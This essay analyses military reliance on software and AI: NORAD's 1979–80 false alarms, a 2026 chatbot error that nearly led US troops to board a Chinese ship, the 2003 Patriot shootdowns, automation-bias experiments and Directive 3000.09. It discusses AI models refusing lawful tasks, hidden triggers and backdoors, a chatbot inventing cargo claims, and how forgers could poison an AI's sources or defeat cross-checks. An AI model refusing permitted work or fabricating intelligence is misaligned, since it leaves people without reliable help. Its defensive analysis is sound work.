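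Contracts are most useful when both sides intend to keep them and want to know what they have agreed. They are much less useful in an emergency, because a unit that suddenly loses its map can't wait for a court ruling. Anthropic's two lawsuits, filed in March, took more than five months to reach a ruling on the merits, although the appeals court had expedited its case. A contract also doesn't bind an intruder, and a government order may override it.

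Anthropic lists narrower steps that Hegseth could have taken instead of the designation. The department could have ended its own contracts with the company, set conditions for accepting the model, or excluded Claude only from systems connected with autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The last option would have fitted the dispute well. It would not have protected an officer from an unexpected refusal by Claude in another system, but acceptance tests could have reduced that risk.

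### Approving every update

If updates need the customer's approval, a supplier can't suddenly change a working system. The customer installs each new version on a separate machine, tests it, and only then allows it onto the network. The signatures described earlier show that the file is the one the customer approved.

For an AI model, this test should also check for refusals. A headquarters could keep a list of 500 tasks that it needs the model to do, including unpleasant but lawful ones, and give them to every new version several times. If the new version declines four tasks that the old one performs, the staff keep the old one until the supplier explains or fixes the change. This addresses the fear that persuaded the appeals court and would be worth doing with all eight suppliers. The test covers only the tasks on the list, so it would probably miss a refusal that depends on unusual circumstances,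 and it does not protect against a hidden trigger.

Approval also takes time, and if an update fixes a flaw that hackers are already using, the customer remains exposed during the wait. Urgent security fixes therefore need a faster route, with a small group of machines receiving them first and a way to return to the previous version. The supplier shouldn't be able to decide alone which updates count as urgent, or it could send any change by that route.

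None of this works for software that runs only on the supplier's equipment. A unit that uses Starlink can refuse an update to its terminal, if the terminal allows it, but cannot control the software on the satellites.

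## False alarms: NORAD in 1979–80 and a Chinese cargo ship in 2026

A commander's screen may show something that isn't there even when the supplier has delivered sound software. In 1979 and 1980, computers at NORAD, the North American air-defence command, several times showed Soviet missiles that nobody had launched. In spring 2026, according to CNN, a chatbot's mistake about a Chinese ship's cargo nearly led American troops to board it. No account suggests that an enemy caused any of these false alarms, so they don't show how easily an attacker could get in, but they do show where planted false information would travel and which checks could stop it.

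### Two ways to detect a missile

The American warning system detected missiles in two physically different ways. Satellites sensed the heat of a burning rocket motor, and ground radars picked up echoes from the missile itself. Senators Hart and Goldwater, who investigated the June 1980 alarms for the Senate Armed Services Committee, call this "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980) and describe it as a critical feature of the design.

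So both kinds of sensor must agree before officers accept a warning of nuclear attack. This works because few things cause false readings in both. Some natural events in the atmosphere or on the ground look like a rocket's heat to a satellite, but they don't return a radar echo that moves like a missile. In 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the Moon, which led to a report of a missile attack. If a heat-sensing satellite had been in service, it would have detected no rocket motors. The senators describe a check that people carry out, rather than a lock that physically prevents action until both kinds of sensor agree.

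Waiting for the second sensor takes time. A missile launched from Soviet territory needed about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and the radars would detect it several minutes after the satellites did. A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive much sooner.

Four command posts received the warnings: NORAD's underground centre in Colorado, the Pentagon, a reserve post in Maryland, and the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers. The satellites and the main radar that watched for submarine-launched missiles sent their data directly to all four, while the remaining radars sent theirs only to NORAD. NORAD also analysed the data and sent its results to the other three posts, so an officer at SAC could compare those results with the data that came directly from the sensors.

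Doubtful signals were common. In 1979 duty officers held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings, and another 78 about readings that might have meant a threat to North America. If NORAD's commander thought a threat was possible, a second type of conference brought in senior officers. A third type would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one by October 1980.

### 9 November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

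*The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a National Security Archive guide to declassified records, reports that NORAD was testing its new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack. The simulation got into the live warning display, and NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers at the time mistakenly reported that somebody at NORAD had loaded the wrong training tape.

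Defence Secretary Harold Brown explained the alarm to President Carter in a secret memo, which the White House aide William Odom forwarded (Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A National Security Archive headline puts the total at 1,400 missiles of all kinds. The data came from a test scenario, so it is unsurprising that the staff could not immediately see they were false. Test scenarios are meant to look like real attacks, as an enemy's forged data would be.

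Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon saw readings on direct lines from the sensors that did not fit a real attack. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Brown wrote that officers had conclusively judged the threat false less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* counts eight minutes from the appearance of the test data to NORAD's assessment that no attack was under way. The two figures may measure different intervals.

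By then NORAD had launched ten fighters. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president. Brown wrote that no nuclear forces had gone to a higher state of alert, but Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, says that bomber and missile forces went on full alert. Brown's memo is the better evidence because he wrote it for the president within two weeks of the false alarm, though he had an interest in reassuring him.

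Official accounts were also sometimes wrong. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979) instructed diplomats to tell the NATO allies that the fighters had taken off because of an earlier alert. According to the political scientist Scott Sagan, whom the National Security Archive cites, there had been no such alert.

The fault was avoidable, because NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing software but did not get one for lack of money. Afterwards it built a test centre outside the mountain for $16 million. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), an audit for Congress, concluded that this type of alarm should not recur, because testing no longer took place on the live system. Keeping the two separate also matters for security, because exercise data already simulates an attack, and anyone who can put it onto a live display, by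 accident or on purpose, can show that attack to the people watching.

### June 1980: twos among the zeros

NORAD sent the other command posts a constant stream of messages to check that its lines were working. The messages were formatted like a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. On 3 June 1980, a 46-cent chip in the equipment that assembled these messages began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

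At 2:26 a.m. in Washington, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. SAC telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller nevertheless sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. The display cleared, and the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's display showed missiles launched from Soviet territory, and later the Pentagon's display showed missiles launched from submarines.

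Hart and Goldwater report that all the command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed no missiles, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. A NORAD talking paper, the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, also records no detection by any sensor system.

A competent intruder could have removed two of these reasons. The chip inserted twos at random, but an intruder in the same equipment could have sent every post the same numbers, growing in a plausible sequence. The first reason would have remained, because the data directly from the satellites and the radar did not pass through that equipment. To defeat that check, the intruder would have had to falsify the direct data as well.

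The military response continued for a time after officers knew the alarm was false. The Pentagon's duty officer called a conference of senior officers partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack. The conference automatically triggered other preparations, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. The president's aircraft taxied into position but stayed on the ground, according to a declassified account from the National Security Archive. Another declassified passage at the archive shows that officers closed the conference 32 minutes after the first false display. SAC ended its alert a minute later.

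Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to try to reproduce the fault, which recurred. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) confirms that a false report of 2,000 missiles appeared at SAC and that some bomber crews started their engines again. NORAD then switched to its backup computer. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests, so the chip is the likely cause but not a certain one.

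The best-known story about these alarms probably comes from June 1980. Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. A second call raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 guide dates this to November 1979, but Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980. The hour fits the June alarm, and stray twos could produce a number like 2,200.

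### Fixes for a fault, and fixes for an intruder

Until June 1980, NORAD's staff could not see what their equipment was sending to the other posts. Afterwards, a screen showed them the outgoing messages, and software compared each message with the data used to produce it. NORAD also changed the line-checking message so that it no longer looked like an attack warning. According to GAO, NORAD's commander also had to release every real attack warning.

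Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check. The sender's computer calculates a number from the message and attaches it, and the receiver's computer repeats the calculation. If a faulty chip turns a zero into a two along the way, the results almost certainly differ. The check protects well against accidents but poorly against an intruder, who can change the message and then calculate a matching number. Stopping that requires a signature made with a secret key, like those that protect an AI model's file.

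SAC's duty officer had previously alerted the bomber crews at any sign of a missile attack. After the change, the officer was instructed, for most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This check helps whether a bad chip or a saboteur produced the false number.

Hart and Goldwater insisted that the false alarms had not brought the United States close to nuclear war, because a crew that starts its engines is many steps away from an order to attack. GAO wrote in 1981 that the alarms had nearly caused an international crisis, and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The senators were right that nobody was about to launch a weapon. But the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had complained to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and a Pentagon official could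 not assure journalists that Soviet officers would not respond to an American alert with one of their own.

Sagan adds that the same errors could have had worse results during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines for training, and one at first seemed to be on a course that might reach the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have shown four real missiles while the display showed hundreds. Officers could still have noticed the mismatch, but they would have had less reason to dismiss the whole warning.

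Hart and Goldwater also asked whether the command posts could have handled a real attack that began with false data. After the June alarms there was "an air of confusion" while staff looked for the source. An enemy could create that confusion deliberately, or cause so many false alarms that officers stopped believing them. In 1979, Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, already saw a complacency that disturbed him.

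### What independence is worth

Suppose a satellite and a radar each wrongly report an attack in one of every 1,000 doubtful cases that officers judge. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together in one case in a million, or about once in 13,000 years at the 1979 rate of 78 possible threats a year. If both reports reach the officers through one corrupted feed, the officers still see two sensors agree, but a single error falsifies both. The sensors' reports are then wrong together in one case in 1,000, or about once in 13 years.

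Even if only one in 100 of each sensor's errors comes from a component that both use, the chance that both are wrong at once rises from one in a million to about 11 in a million. To estimate how much protection a second sensor gives, engineers therefore need to check whether it shares a power supply, software, data link or database with the first, as well as how often it fails.

These numbers describe accidents, but an intruder who controls the shared feed can make both reports wrong on a day they choose. Protection then depends on how many separate systems the intruder has to enter and how different those systems are.

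Requiring two sensors to agree also makes missed or late warnings more likely. If each sensor independently fails to detect 1 real attack in 100, the rule will miss or delay the warning for about 2 in 100. An enemy can also delay the response by blinding just one sensor. That risk is acceptable when a false alarm could start a nuclear war, but it may be too high for a ship defending itself against an incoming missile, where waiting for a second sensor can mean losing the ship.

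### Petrov and human control of nuclear weapons

In September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow when its computers reported one American missile and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, before ground radars could have confirmed or disproved an attack. He later said that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, and that he did not fully trust the new satellite system. Investigators blamed the alarm on sunlight reflected from high clouds.

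Petrov was right, but a forger could have defeated his main argument by showing him 500 missiles. His distrust of the satellites would have been harder to overcome, but it depended on his temperament, and another officer on the same shift might have reported an attack.

Brown similarly argued to Carter in June 1980 that "human safeguards" would prevent any irreversible action, though he warned him in July that an unrelated fault might someday cause another false alert. As a more specific safeguard, Hart and Goldwater recommended separating the officers who decide whether the country is under attack from those who direct the response. An officer who has just prepared the bombers may find it hard to judge calmly whether that was necessary.

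A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control would have held throughout the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, when people made every decision but some of them were shown false information. It would also hold if an AI model merged the sensor data, estimated how many missiles were coming and recommended a response, as long as a person gave the order. By Gates's account, Brzezinski believed a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. In that time, a president could do little more than accept or reject what the screens showed.

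The Soviet Union's Perimeter system shows that a launch system can involve people who would know little beyond the information it gave them. According to the National Security Archive, Perimeter could launch a semi-automatic strike under set conditions, such as nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and no contact with the leadership. A few officers in a bunker would then launch rockets that transmitted firing orders to the missiles in their silos.

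A more useful commitment would therefore also cover the warning. It could require two physically different kinds of sensor, with at least one line to the decision-makers that bypasses any AI model used to combine the data. Without that line, an error or backdoor in the model would have the same effect as the single corrupted feed in the calculation above.

### The Chinese ship

The NORAD officers had a second line on the same desk and only minutes to use it. The officers who prepared to board a Chinese ship in 2026 had more time but apparently did not look at the original evidence until late.

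During the war with Iran, a US special operations analyst used a chatbot to examine intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, relaying CNN, reports that the intelligence came from Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepted signals, and its answer was that the ship carried parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military.

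That second step added no evidence. A model normally keeps a text's claims when it rewrites it, so it would have kept the false one. It might also have removed wording that expressed doubt. A report in the usual format looks already checked, unlike an answer in a chat window. The officers who received this report treated it as ordinary intelligence.

Four sources told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, according to Gulf News' *AI-generated report nearly sparked US military action against China*. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two others said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely and found that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo. They called off the boarding and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime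 Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

Much of this is unconfirmed. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo*. Business Today writes that commanders had authorised the interception, while the other accounts describe only preparations. CNN could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product, or what the ship was carrying. One source nevertheless called the report "entirely false". Officials may have ruled out nuclear parts without telling CNN what the cargo was.

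It is also unclear what made the officials look again. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) and the other outlets' articles all relay the same CNN story, so their agreement does not independently confirm it. The claim that the report "almost started a war" comes from a single anonymous source. It is easier to accept The Maritime Executive's judgement that a boarding would almost certainly have caused a serious diplomatic incident.

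An enemy could cause the same kind of error without breaking into any system. The chatbot might have given the same answer if an enemy had put a forged cargo document on a public website, or staged a conversation on a radio channel it knew the Americans were monitoring. The enemy would gain if the United States boarded a neutral ship, and investigators might later blame the chatbot and never look for a forger. Homeland Security News Wire cites the ship as an example of the danger of mixing secret and public data.

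### Checking a report before acting on it

The simplest check is to link each important claim to the document or intercept it rests on, and have a second analyst open the link. If a model invented the claim, the source will either not exist or be about something else. This check would very likely have exposed the claim about nuclear cargo as false, if the accounts are right that the chatbot made it up. It is much less useful against forgery, because a forged document exists and supports the claim.

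Detecting a forgery requires a source that the forger could not easily reach, such as photographs of the ship being loaded or an informant in the port. A second chatbot that searches the same files is not an independent check, just as a second screen connected to NORAD's message equipment would not have been. It may repeat the same forged document even if it uses a different model.

If the report had carried a label saying that AI helped write it, the officers would have known earlier the fact that seems to have raised doubts later. But labels become less useful as AI use grows. If nine in ten reports carry one, a busy officer can no longer use it to decide which reports to distrust. Marking the individual claims that no person has checked against the original evidence would be more informative.

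The Maritime Executive reported that, according to CNN's sources, similar errors had happened before and the armed forces had no common standard for catching them. One source told CNN that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". The speed brought little benefit here, because a cargo ship takes days to cross an ocean and the navy could have followed it while somebody checked the manifest. Automation bias, which the experiments in the next section measure, may also have contributed.

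### A warning that nobody connected

Business Today reports that a US missile strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 civilians, including more than 120 children. It cites a Bloomberg report that Pentagon investigations found an analyst had recorded years earlier, in a digital tool, that the former naval building was now a school. But nobody had ever linked that tool to the main target database, and planners kept using outdated images.

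The armed forces also have an optional procedure called target vetting, in which people check the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that it is unclear whether anyone used the procedure in this case.

The analyst's note was independent of the target database, so an error there could not have changed it. But NORAD's direct sensor lines stopped the false alarms because officers could see their data beside the processed data, and at Minab nobody compared the note with the target database. Merging the two databases would have put the note in front of the planners, but it would also have let an intruder in the merged database both delete the warning and alter the target.

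A safer arrangement keeps the records separate and has software search all of them before anyone approves a strike. The search could list every entry about a building within, say, 200 metres of the target, and the approving officer would have to explain in writing why any contrary entry was wrong. The target database would have read-only access to the other records. In a dense city, the search might return dozens of old notes for every target, and someone would have to read them all, even in a campaign that strikes 1,000 targets in a day.

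## Manual override: the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and Directive 3000.09

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery had about one minute to decide whether the object flying towards them was a missile, whereas a planner who wants to search old records before a strike can usually spare an hour. The crew could have held their fire, but they launched and killed both men aboard a British Tornado jet.

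Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them by computer and shoots them down with interceptor missiles. Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, Patriots shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Neither loss involved an intruder. But an attacker who wanted a battery to fire on friendly aircraft would only have to reproduce the effects of the ordinary faults in these cases, which gave the aircraft a wrong label and the crew nothing on the screen to make them doubt it.

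### The Tornado

The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, the Tornado was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait and had just begun to descend. A Patriot battery watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles detected it. The battery's computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, and the battery's crew saw the symbol for one coming directly at them.

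The battery then sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a radio challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically. When no answer came, the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules allowed.

The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad, because engineers had based them on the many types worldwide. A descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

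The IFF reply was missing for two separate reasons. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that did not show in the cockpit. The Patriot battery could send the encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted one that all coalition aircraft used. Loading them might not have helped if a power failure had silenced the whole transponder, and the inquiry concluded only that their absence made the accident more likely.

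The inquiry says the battery was operating "autonomously", meaning that it had no direct link to its battalion headquarters because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. It relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace. The ministry writes that the crew launched the missile, so the system did not fire by itself. The public accounts do not name the firing mode the crew had selected.

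The crew could have overridden the computer by not firing, but they had no evidence against its classification. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had given them little practice in spotting false alarms. Waiting also looked dangerous, since a real anti-radiation missile would have hit them. Yet the inquiry found that a delay would probably have saved the Tornado, because its changing flight path would have led the computer to reclassify it.

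The American investigation emphasised the transponder. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command concluded that the transponder's failure led Patriot to misidentify the aircraft and that the crew had followed the rules. Both findings are compatible with the British ones. But if one broken transponder can get a friendly aircraft shot down, the criteria and the rules need fixing as much as the transponder.

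### The F/A-18

Much less is public about the second case. The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots hit Lieutenant Nathan White's F/A-18 on 2 April as he was flying back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents but published only a summary. It states that Patriot classified one of the two aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile. The F/A-18 must therefore have been the one classified as a ballistic missile. The summary doesn't explain the mistake, describe what the Patriot crew saw or state how long they had, so the case can't show whether an override was practical.

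In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked another American fighter, whose pilot took the battery for an enemy one and bombed its radar, according to Fox News.

The Defense Science Board found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises, and that air-defence systems shared too little information. It also criticised Patriot for operating largely automatically. Automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks, but in 30 days of war Patriots engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties.

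With so few missiles among so many aircraft, even very good software gives a lot of false warnings. Suppose the software recognised every missile and mistook only one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would have given about four false warnings alongside the nine real ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would have been false. A crew trained mostly against simulated missiles would have expected far fewer false warnings.

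The automation also did what the Army had bought it for. The board counted eight of the nine interceptions as successes and the ninth as a probable one, and none of the incoming missiles caused damage or deaths. The board still recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require different software, displays and training.

### How much time an override needs

An override can work only if somebody notices that something is wrong, understands it, decides what to do, and gets the order to the machine before the action becomes irreversible.

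The table applies this condition to a Patriot crew with one minute, and to a surveillance drone whose navigation has failed. The drone is flying at 120 kilometres an hour towards a neutral country's border 30 kilometres away, so its operator has 15 minutes. Apart from the crew's one minute, the figures are invented.

| Step | Battery with a radio relay | Battery with its own data link | Drone, operator watching only it | Drone, operator watching six |
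|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 2 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Understand | 50 seconds | 20 seconds | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Decide | 8 seconds | 8 seconds | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Transmit | 2 seconds | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Total | 65 seconds | 35 seconds | 9 minutes | 16 minutes |
| Time available | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The battery crews decide equally fast. The crew with the relay fails because asking headquarters about the track takes too long. A faster stop button would save at most two seconds. The busy drone operator has 15 times as long as that crew but still fails, because nobody looks at the drone for nine minutes.

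All four columns assume that somebody notices that something is wrong. The crew that shot down the Tornado apparently never did, and a good forger would try to make sure that nobody does. A forger can also shorten the time available. A missile flying at 900 metres a second takes a minute to cover 54 kilometres, so a false track that first appears 18 kilometres away leaves the crew 20 seconds, which would be too little even for the crew with its own data link.

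Armed forces can save time by planning ahead. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft. A crew that knows the route and height at which friendly jets return can see within seconds that a track fits. An enemy who learns the route can use it too, so planners have to change it often and tell every battery, including one whose radios are still on a ship.

Detecting the target farther away also helps, and so does being able to destroy an interceptor after launch. If the interceptor flies for 20 seconds and the crew can destroy it until the last three, they gain 17 seconds to change their minds.

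### Experiments on automation bias

People may not question the machine even when they have time to. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested this with 9,000 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The samples were representative of adults, except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers.

Participants judged from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of ten or seven seconds, in which features were partly or fully hidden. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice from a supposed team member, described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

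People with the least knowledge and experience of AI had an estimated 20 per cent probability of changing an answer after AI advice. The probability was 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that they learn its limits as they gain more.

The AI's advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake. Participants averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing loses little by following advice. Those who got all five right changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Skill at the task therefore seems to matter about as much as knowledge of AI.

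In a follow-up, *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets training as officers at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison covered only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to check the advice. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

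Those figures understate the problem because they also count rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the share, estimated with a statistical model, was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public. The cadets were also better at telling good advisers from bad ones. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser, human or AI, had supposedly been tested extensively, and in 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested.

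Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the difference, but they did not test that. The cadets got 77 per cent of practice answers right, against 52 per cent for the public. The difference remains after controlling for practice scores, so skill alone is unlikely to explain it. The public also took part three years earlier than the cadets, before chatbots were common.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. This finding is less reliable, because the number of rounds counted is about what one would get by including every easier round with AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many rounds in which people's first answer was already right and they had nothing to change.

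Even the 8.3 per cent is too optimistic for a crew with a falsified picture, because the cadets could compare the AI's advice with a genuine image of the aircraft. If an intruder has altered the data behind both the picture and the recommendation, even a careful officer who compares them will find that they agree. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was in much the same position when its only further check, the IFF query, seemed to confirm the label.

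An attacker can also benefit from a system's good record. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An intruder could leave a system alone for a year, while its operators learn to trust it, and then falsify one track on the day of an attack.

Telling crews to be more suspicious of the system could cause the opposite error. In 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. An override gives people the final say, so it helps only when they have information that the system lacks.

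### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main rule on such weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers behind both experiments, was then a Pentagon policy official. Breaking Defense (2023) reports that he called the revision "not a major policy change" and said it set requirements rather than prohibiting any particular weapon.

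The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve every shot, and "appropriate" can mean very different things for a missile defence battery and a bomber. The Patriot crew arguably met this standard, since they decided to fire. The requirement would protect more people if it also included giving operators enough time to decide and a source of information that the weapon's own computer does not control.

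The second requirement is rigorous testing of hardware and software, including realistic operational tests. To be 95 per cent confident that software misidentifies fewer than one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile, testers need about 30,000 flights without an error. Nobody will fly that many for a test, so most have to be simulated, and the Patriot cases show that the simulation has to resemble a sky crowded with friendly aircraft, some with broken transponders. Someone also has to act on the results. Exercises had exposed the weakness of IFF long before the war, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it.

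The directive also requires protection against tampering and cyberattack, in proportion to the harm that an unintended attack or outside interference could do. This should make it harder for an intruder to take over the weapon or change its classification criteria. These protections do little against false sensor data, because a battery secure against intrusion will still track a false radar echo.

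Finally, trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The directive sets no maximum time for deactivation, so a reviewer who checked only that a clear procedure existed could miss that it takes 40 seconds when the crew has 20. Testers could time all four steps with ordinary crews, at night and with one radio broken, and compare the slowest results with the time available.

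*Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief by a former head of AI at a US intelligence agency, proposes applying the directive's testing standard to the general AI models that the Pentagon is now adopting. That would be an improvement, because the directive leaves out much of what earlier sections described. DefenseScoop (2023) reports that the directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that do not count as weapons. It therefore excludes the surveillance drone in the table. It apparently also excludes software like Maven when used only to recommend targets, even though a false entry in such software could send a bomber to the wrong building.

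CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* favours treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system. This would close the gap, but it could require weapons-level testing for every change to a map database. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects more broadly that the directive is an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons.

### Changes in 2026, and a rule that other countries share

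CSIS reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary 90 days, until early September, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. In late July Just Security, a website on law and national security, still described the update as pending, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it since. Yearly reviews could keep the rules in step with the technology, but they also give officials a regular opportunity to loosen them.

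In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets, which is not public but which Bloomberg reviewed. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries Bloomberg's story, the doctrine describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine also says that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

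The reply doesn't contradict the passage, because the reply describes the present and the passage describes a possible future. But if operators moved from initiating actions to monitoring them, the time condition would matter much more, because a slow or confused operator would no longer delay an action. The doctrine acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide them.

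The closest widely supported counterpart outside the United States is the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Under its training provision, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, personnel who use military AI or approve its use should understand its limits well enough to make sound judgements and reduce the risk of automation bias. A draft from UN talks on autonomous weapons in May 2025 goes a little further and would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" that bias.

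The declaration covers military AI generally, including decision-support software that Directive 3000.09 leaves out. It applies to both the officer who approves a strike and the operator at the console. But it is a political commitment that no court or inspector enforces, whereas the directive binds the US armed forces and the officials who buy their weapons. A country could usefully go beyond both by publishing how often its crews detect planted errors in exercises.

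### Shut-off controls as targets

A hold-fire control blocks a battery from launching but leaves its radar and computer running. An officer can use it on doubt alone, because lifting the block takes only a moment. The order still has to reach the battery, and on the night the Tornado was lost, headquarters could reach the crew only through a neighbouring unit's radio.

A drone needs a rule for when it loses its link. It can fly home, but flying home may show an observer where its base is, and depends on navigation that an enemy may be falsifying, as Iran claimed to have done to the RQ-170. It can destroy itself, which keeps it out of enemy hands but drops debris on whoever is below. Waiting before either step avoids losing drones to short gaps in the signal. But a drone that waits two minutes at 180 kilometres an hour flies another six kilometres with nobody in control. During that time it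 should at least not choose new targets.

Time and area limits work without a communications link. An operator might allow a weapon to attack only between 14:00 and 14:20 and only inside a square five kilometres wide. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires a weapon to stop or ask the operator if it cannot finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. But an area limit works only if the weapon calculates its position correctly. If false satellite signals shift that calculated position by eight kilometres, the permitted square shifts too, perhaps onto a village. Inertial sensors can detect a shift that large on a short flight.

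An enemy can also attack all these controls. Someone who can send a valid hold-fire order can stop a battery from firing just before the missiles arrive. If drones fly home whenever they lose their link, an enemy can send them away by jamming it. Designers can instead let a weapon continue until it receives a stop signal, but then jamming can block that signal.

The better default depends on which mistake does more harm. A surveillance drone that returns unnecessarily loses a few hours of work, so it should stop even on weak evidence. A false hold-fire order to a battery that protects a city could lead to hundreds of deaths, so that battery needs proof that the order is genuine. A signature made with a secret key can provide that proof, and each battery should have its own key. If 40 batteries accept the same key, a thief who extracts it from a single captured set can stop all 40 from firing.

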